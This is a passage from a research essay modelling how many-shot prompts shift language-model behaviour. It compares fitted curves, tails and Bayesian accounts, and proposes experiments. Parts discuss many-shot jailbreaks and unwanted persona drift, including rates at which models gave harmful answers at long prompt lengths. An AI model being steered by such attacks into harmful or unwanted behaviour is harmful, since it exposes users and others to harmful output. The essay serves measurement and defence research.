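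Given these two rates, the influence of one reply shrinks to 57% of its previous size with each further reply, and to about 6% of its original size after five. Even this may overstate the effect of history, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other. A model might refuse two in a row because both were on a subject it avoids. When they shuffled the questions, the persistence weakened.

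Models can also change their answers faster than a running total of evidence would allow. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and language models a game in which made-up words called for the response "left" or "right". Occasionally, every correct response reversed without warning. In some sessions, open-weight models made one error after a reversal and then correctly answered about 80% of the next questions, which used words they had not yet seen under the new rule. In other sessions, they recovered slowly.

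Zeng and Wang sorted sessions by accuracy on that same question, which partly explains the 80%. Still, such a fast recovery makes sense for a player who knows that rules can change. If the player strictly added up evidence, recovery would require enough new evidence to outweigh everything that supported the old rule. But a player who expects a switch can treat one surprising result as a sign that the old evidence no longer applies.

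The bound in a many-shot prompt is therefore better understood as the 50% mark on a smooth readout than as a point of commitment. The model's probabilities change as examples accumulate, and later text can still change them after they cross 50%. How the return depends on the number of counterexamples is much less certain. The available results suggest a faster return than equal steps would give, but no published study appears to have taken a model past N\* with ordinary shots, added different numbers of counterexamples and recorded the log-odds.

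### When the model writes its own examples

A model could still become committed to a behaviour once it starts to write. In most many-shot experiments, the experimenter supplies every earlier answer, and the model gives only the last one. But in a long reply, the model also processes its own earlier words. If a prompt makes refusal and compliance equally likely, the reply might open with either, and the rest will tend to follow the opening. In a longer conversation, the whole reply then acts like another shot. Two conversations with identical prompts could diverge after one random draw, even though nothing irreversible happened at the 50% line.

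Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured how much less often a model changes its mind when it can see its first answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice attributed to another model, and then asked for a final choice. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others they replaced that answer with "xx". The model changed its mind 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible, it never changed its mind unless the advice disagreed.

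The model was less likely to change its answer when that answer was visible, but contrary advice could still change it. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave contrary advice more weight than Bayes' rule would justify.

The clearest hint of a real lock-in comes from Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a two-option game in which the reward switched from one option to the other. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the newly rewarded option, and in some of the 32 runs it kept choosing the old one throughout. Its earlier choices may have outweighed the rewards, but a model that had simply learned to repeat itself would behave the same way.

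Changes in behaviour seem less permanent in conversations between models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Copies of the same model settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models were paired, they moved towards each other's style, some much more than others. Ko and Geiping call these styles attractors, states that a system tends to settle into. A strong enough disturbance can move a system out of an attractor, which is not possible with an absorbing bound.

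The method of hiding answers would also work for many-shot prompts. After a model crosses its threshold, a researcher could let it write several replies, then add counterexamples with those replies either visible or hidden. If the model returned to its original behaviour sooner with the replies hidden, then seeing its own replies would explain part of its apparent commitment.

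## Where does the S-curve fit fail, and what else could explain it?

The belief dynamics model closely matches measured averages between the first few shots and about 128, but so do several formulas based on quite different ideas. Their predictions differ mainly at the ends of the curve, where researchers have run few experiments.

### The upper tail

Once a behaviour is almost certain, the useful quantity is what remains, the probability that the model still gives its ordinary answer. In the belief dynamics model, that is approximately

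exp( −b − γN^(1−α) )

Mathematicians call this a stretched exponential. It falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but much faster than a power law. In the running example (b = −6, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5), it drops from 0.0025 at 64 shots to about 0.00000002 at 256. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 that also passes through 0.0025 at 64 shots only halves it, to 0.0012. A million prompts of 256 shots would then produce about 1,200 ordinary answers under the power law and probably none under the belief dynamics model. (The comparison is only about the tail. Extended back to a single shot, this power law would already put the behaviour at 98%.)

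The same formulas apply to jailbreaks and to prompts full of good examples. With good examples, the remaining probability is that of unwanted behaviour, so the difference between one in a thousand and one in fifty million is important, though a developer may not care whether a jailbreak works 99.9% of the time or almost always.

The tail is also where the formula of Bigelow and colleagues departs furthest from the power law behind its derivation, A/n^α for the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the n-th answer. In the running example, A is γ(1 − α), or 0.75:

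| Shots | NLL assumed, 0.75/√N | NLL implied by the formula | Slope of the implied curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 4.5 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.69 | −2.2 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 0.0025 | −6 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.00000002 | −12 |

The slope is measured on logarithmic axes, where a power law with exponent 0.5 has a slope of −0.5 everywhere. The two NLL columns cross at about 27 shots. The derivation fixes the evidence only up to a constant, so a fairer comparison lets the height of the power law vary. The curve 6.1/√N then stays within 13% of the formula from 2 to 8 shots, while the behaviour is still unlikely. It is more than twice as high as the formula at 16 shots and about 300 times as high at 64.

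The straight lines that Anil and colleagues found on logarithmic axes therefore favour the power law, because the belief dynamics curve keeps bending downwards. The belief dynamics formula can still produce a straight line if α is close to 1, because its evidence term then grows like ln N and the remaining probability follows a power law with exponent γ(1 − α). But with α that close to 1, the data barely determine the starting point, as one of the fits to the grid-and-ring task showed.

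The published fits were very unlikely to reveal the problem, because they stop at 128 shots and the loss that Bigelow and colleagues minimised is not very sensitive to errors in the tail. That loss, cross-entropy, penalises a formula for giving low probability to what happened. If the true remaining probability at 256 shots were 0.0012, the formula's error there would add about 0.013 to the loss, which is less than the 0.020 added by predicting 60% in the middle of the curve when the truth is 50%.

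### Ceilings and lapses

Some curves appear to level off below 100%, as GPT-4.1's did at about 90% in the persona experiments. The belief dynamics formula cannot produce this plateau because its log-odds rise without limit.

Psychologists who study perception have long had this problem. They plot how often a person detects a light or a sound against its strength, and the resulting S-curve is the psychometric function. Even when the signal is unmistakable, people sometimes blink or press the wrong key. The usual remedy is an extra parameter, the lapse rate:

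p = floor + (1 − floor − lapse rate) × S-curve

The floor and ceiling that Kowalyshyn and colleagues added to the belief dynamics model have the same effect. The power law of Anil and colleagues already has a ceiling, because its NLL never falls below K and so the probability never exceeds exp(−K). For example, K = 0.105 gives a ceiling of 90%.

Leaving out the lapse rate can distort the whole fit. Suppose a researcher scores the formula on individual answers and one of the 256-shot prompts gets an ordinary answer. The running example gives that answer a probability of exp(−18), so the answer lowers the log-likelihood by 18. A lapse rate of 1% would reduce that drop to 4.6. Without the lapse rate, the fitting software has to flatten the whole curve to accommodate that one answer.

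A ceiling also raises the threshold N\*, even when the evidence accumulates in the same way. In the running example, a ceiling of 90% moves the 50% point from 16 shots to 17, and a ceiling of 60% moves it to 26. With a ceiling below 50%, the probability of the behaviour never reaches 50%. This could matter a good deal for harmful requests. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 39% and 73% of them at 205 shots, and the rates were still rising, so their ceilings are unknown.

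A lapse rate alone doesn't explain why lapses happen. An answer may be scored as ordinary because the question is ambiguous, because the unwanted character would also answer that way, or because the grader made a mistake. If the ceiling differs between sets of questions, the questions probably cause it rather than the model.

### Smooth averages from sharp switches

Averaging over questions can also produce a smooth S-curve when the model switches abruptly on each question, if the switch comes at different numbers of shots for different questions. The average at N shots is then the share of questions that have already switched. In the running example, 5% of questions would switch by 4 shots, half by 16 and 95% by 36.

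The parameters would also have a different meaning. A γ of 1.5 would describe how similar the questions are (the square roots of their thresholds would have a standard deviation of 1.2), not how much evidence a shot provides. Collecting one answer from each prompt would not distinguish the two explanations. At 16 shots, half the answers would be unwanted whether every prompt had a 50% chance of producing an unwanted answer or half the prompts always produced one and the rest never did. A researcher needs the log-odds for each prompt, or many answers to the same prompt.

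Item response theory, which designers of school tests use, would suit this problem because it gives each question its own difficulty instead of assuming that all are equally hard. Here each question would get its own threshold, which requires asking the same question at several values of N. In their prompts for sampled answers, Anil and colleagues used the same final questions at every length, whereas Bigelow and colleagues drew a random question for each sequence. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than raw data, and they compare this with crowds whose combined judgement is nearly optimal although the individuals' judgements are not.

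Averaging can change the tail as well. Suppose the remaining probability on each question falls exponentially, as exp(−rN), which is how an accumulator with equal steps behaves once it is well past its threshold. Let the rate r vary between questions according to a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with shape k and mean k/n₀. The average is then exactly

( 1 + N/n₀ )^(−k)

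which has the form of the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues tried. With k = 1 and a mean rate of 0.1 per shot:

| Shots | Every question has rate 0.1 | Rates vary around 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 9% |
| 1,000 | Effectively 0 | 1% |

The few questions with very low rates make up nearly all of the average in long prompts. In a well-known precedent from psychology, researchers believed for decades that people get faster with practice according to a power law. A reanalysis then suggested that individuals improve roughly exponentially and that averaging over them creates the power law.

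If the same is true here, the straight lines that Anil and colleagues found could appear even if each shot adds the same amount of evidence within any given question. Bigelow and colleagues discounted later shots to fit the power law, so the discount might be needed only for averages. This is a mathematical possibility, and testing it would require curves for single questions.

### A law with equal steps

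In the Bayesian scaling law of Arora and colleagues, each shot adds the same amount, k × ln(P₊ / P₋), to the log-odds of the unwanted task. If w is the probability that corresponds to those log-odds, the probability of the unwanted answer is

p = w × P₊ + (1 − w) × P₋

P₊ and P₋, the probabilities of the answer under the unwanted task and under the alternative, are therefore the upper and lower limits of p. With no shots and a low prior, p is close to P₋. With many shots, it approaches P₊ exponentially. Suppose P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.05, k is 0.13 and the prior log-odds are −6. Each shot then adds about 0.375 to the log-odds, and w reaches 50% at 16 shots, when p is 47.5%.

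The derivation treats every example as identical, and k was added later. P₊ and P₋ set both the ends of the curve and the size of each step, which makes the law less flexible than the belief dynamics formula with a separate floor and ceiling.

On real language models, the kind of answer affected the fit far more than the choice of law. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the mean probability. Each range covers the Bayesian law, the power law, the bounded power law and the logistic curve. The personality column averages the results for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism.

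| Model | Yes/no personality questions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5–2.2% | 80–81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3–1.9% | 19–20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.0–1.7% | 35% |

Part of the gap arises because a small absolute error is a large percentage of a low mean. Still, an error of 80% means that no law usefully described the smallest model's curve. For the harmful requests, Arora and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed opening phrase, so these figures are not rates of harmful answers.

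Forecasting separated the laws better, but only when the forecast used very little data. For the small models trained on artificial data, averaging the errors that Arora and colleagues publish gives:

| Share of curve used for the fit | Bayesian | Power law | Logistic | Bounded power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
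| 50% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The Bayesian law clearly leads at 5%, but at 10% it no longer leads the power law. It may do well early because it has fewer ways to go wrong. That would be an advantage in forecasting, but it would make the early success weak evidence about the mechanism.

Arora and colleagues argue in an appendix that the toy attention model of Anil and colleagues must be wrong about the mechanism, because it predicts a pure power law while curves that flatten at both ends fit better. That conclusion seems too strong, because most of the differences in fit between the laws on real models were not statistically significant, and the toy derivation covers only large N.

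### What training changes

The main attraction of the Bayesian law is that its parameters can be interpreted. Arora and colleagues used it to ask whether training after pretraining changes a model's prior for a task or its knowledge of the task. They took small models pretrained on five artificial sources of text and fine-tuned them on one of the five. A little fine-tuning strongly changed the prior but left the knowledge of each source mostly intact. More fine-tuning also lowered the fitted probabilities for the other four sources.

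Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to prefer one text in each pair over the other. It reduced the fitted probabilities even for the favoured source and changed the curves so much that every law fitted worse. Typical errors were about 3% before further training, 7% after fine-tuning and 8% to 9% after preference optimisation. An S-curve that fits one version of a model may therefore have the wrong shape for the next version.

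In Llama 3.1 8B, chat training lowered the prior of the unwanted behaviours, but the fitted values suggest that other things changed as well:

| Questions | Ceiling P₊ before | Ceiling P₊ after | k before | k after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 61–63% | 99–100% | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Narcissism | 53–62% | 98–100% | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Machiavellianism | 61–62% | 99–100% | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Harmful requests | 85% | 39% | 0.015 | 0.035 |

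The ranges cover the trait and its opposite, which were fitted together. On the personality questions, the ceiling rose and k fell by more than half. A lower k does not necessarily mean a lower drift, because the size of each step also depends on P₋. On the harmful requests, the ceiling fell from 85% to 39%, so the posterior probability of the unwanted task can approach 1 while the measured probability of a harmful answer levels off well below 50%. The ceiling may have fallen only because the chat model words its harmful answers differently, but the prior alone cannot represent this change.

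### Is in-context learning Bayesian at all?

Arora and colleagues avoid claiming that language models are Bayesian, because laws without a Bayesian basis fit just as well. Other researchers have tested the idea directly, mostly with coin tosses, for which they can calculate the right answer.

A Bayesian who has seen 50 tosses should give the same probability of heads for the 51st toss as for the 100th. Imagining the tosses in between adds no information, so it should not change the prediction on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it by giving models 50 tosses and having them generate more. Most models passed when they generated 25 more tosses, although GPT-4 failed some of the tests, and failures were more common when they generated 100 more. Most models also failed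 with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on an invented medical task. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank too slowly as the data grew.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence about many-shot prompts than they seem, because a model that generates its own data can make a mistake at every step. With a 1% chance of a mistake per toss, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes accumulate, and kept most of their tests short for that reason. In a many-shot prompt, the experimenter writes all the examples, so the model's mistakes don't enter the data. But a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent must also ignore their order, and models often failed to do so in the letter-counting and button experiments.

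*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. All the models it tested started with a bias towards heads. Those without chat training kept predicting roughly 60% to 80% heads even when the prompt stated a different rate. Including actual tosses in the prompt worked better than stating the rate. Three tosses noticeably improved the predictions, although 100 did not remove the error completely.

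Gupta and colleagues then switched the coin from 75% heads to 25% after 50 of 100 tosses. Ordinary Bayesian updating weighs all tosses equally, so it ends up predicting about 50% heads. The language models adapted faster, and a version of Bayes' rule in which old tosses gradually lose weight described them well. If each toss lost 5% of its weight at every step, the final prediction would be about 29%. They attribute most of the models' errors to bad priors rather than bad updating, which is generous, since forgetting old tosses is a change to the updating. Forgetting would be sensible for an observer who thinks the coin might change, but then a model that adds up all the evidence with equal weight is the wrong one.

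*BayesBench* (2026) points to another departure. Its coin test gives a model one toss per turn for 100 turns, with the true rate of heads at 25%, 50% or 75%. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went almost to 0% or 100%. For comparison, the correct probability after 75 heads in 100 tosses is 74.5%. Larger models may be treating each toss as stronger evidence than it is. But the prompt asked them to predict the next flip, and "heads" is the best single guess whenever heads is more likely. A model that always gives its best guess would look overconfident on this measure even if it had estimated the rate perfectly.

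This weakens the case for interpreting the fitted parameters as beliefs. If a language model gives old evidence too little weight or new evidence too much, b describes only where the curve starts and γ only how fast it rises. The model could still be an accumulator, since an accumulator can weigh evidence wrongly and still be predictable.

### Evidence or length?

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* found that a prompt's length can matter apart from its content, and that attack success does not always rise with the number of examples. These findings challenge all evidence-accumulation models. Text that is equally probable under both behaviours has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, so it should not change the total evidence, however long it is.

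In most many-shot experiments, the examples are of similar length, so N and the length of the prompt rise together and γ combines the effects of both. A good fit in N therefore doesn't show how much of the change comes from evidence. Anil and colleagues describe one way length could have its own effect. In their toy model, some attention always goes to the marker at the start of the text, and the marker's share shrinks as the prompt grows. This alone produces a term proportional to 1/N, the same power law they get from averaging the examples. An experiment on harmless traits could separate the two effects by varying the length and number of examples independently.

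### A decisive comparison

A better test would give every formula the same data and make it forecast longer prompts. Suppose that all the candidates agree that 0.0025 of the probability remains at 64 shots. Their predictions for 256 shots then differ enormously. These are derivations from the formulas, with the threshold at 16 shots where the formula needs one:

| Formula | Parameters for one behaviour | Remaining probability at 256 shots |
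|---|---|---|
| Belief dynamics with a ceiling of 99.75% | 4 | 0.0025 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5, no floor | 2 | 0.0012 |
| Log-odds rising with ln N | 2 | 0.000006 |
| Belief dynamics | 3 | 0.00000002 |
| Drift-diffusion, fixed sample | 2 | About 10^(−12) |
| Equal steps from log-odds of −6 | 2 | About 10^(−18) |

Counting answers would separate only the first two formulas from the rest. In 2,500 answers, the ceiling predicts about six ordinary ones, the power law predicts three, and the other four formulas predict none. Log-odds could separate all six formulas if rounding inside the model doesn't make them too imprecise. Bigelow and colleagues stored their models' weights at a reduced precision of 4 bits to save computing power. This is reasonable when looking for a threshold, but risky when measuring a tail.

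A researcher could fit each formula on prompts of up to 32 shots and test it on prompts of 64 to 1,024. At around 50 tokens per yes/no question, the longest prompt would be about 50,000 tokens, which many current models can read. Some questions should appear only in the test, so that a formula can't score well just because its fitted parameters reflect which questions are easy.

Scoring should use individual prompts instead of averages. Each formula would need a noise term for how much the log-odds vary between prompts, and its score would be the probability it gave to all the measured results. Gradual accumulation would then score better than sharp switches if most prompts near the threshold had log-odds close to 0, and worse if nearly all of them had log-odds far above or below 0. The comparison should also include a version with a separate threshold for each question, because otherwise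 differences between questions could be mistaken for a property of the evidence.

Extra parameters have to earn their place. One common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, is

(number of parameters) × ln(number of results) − 2 × log-likelihood

and lower is better. With 2,000 independent results, a lapse rate has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.8 to be worth including. Results from the same question are not independent, so the real requirement should be stricter. The forecast is a useful second check. For five tasks, the free version of the Bayesian law has 31 parameters and the shared version 16, and it was the free version that forecast so badly from the first 5% of the curve.

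Finally, the same models should give free-form answers as well as Yes or No. For a harmless trait such as an interest in science, the researcher could collect several free-form answers per prompt, have two different graders judge them and check a sample by hand. The formula fitted to the yes/no answers would then have to predict the free-form ones, with only its floor and ceiling allowed to change. This is the hardest part of the test and the most relevant to developers, because users mostly read free-form answers.
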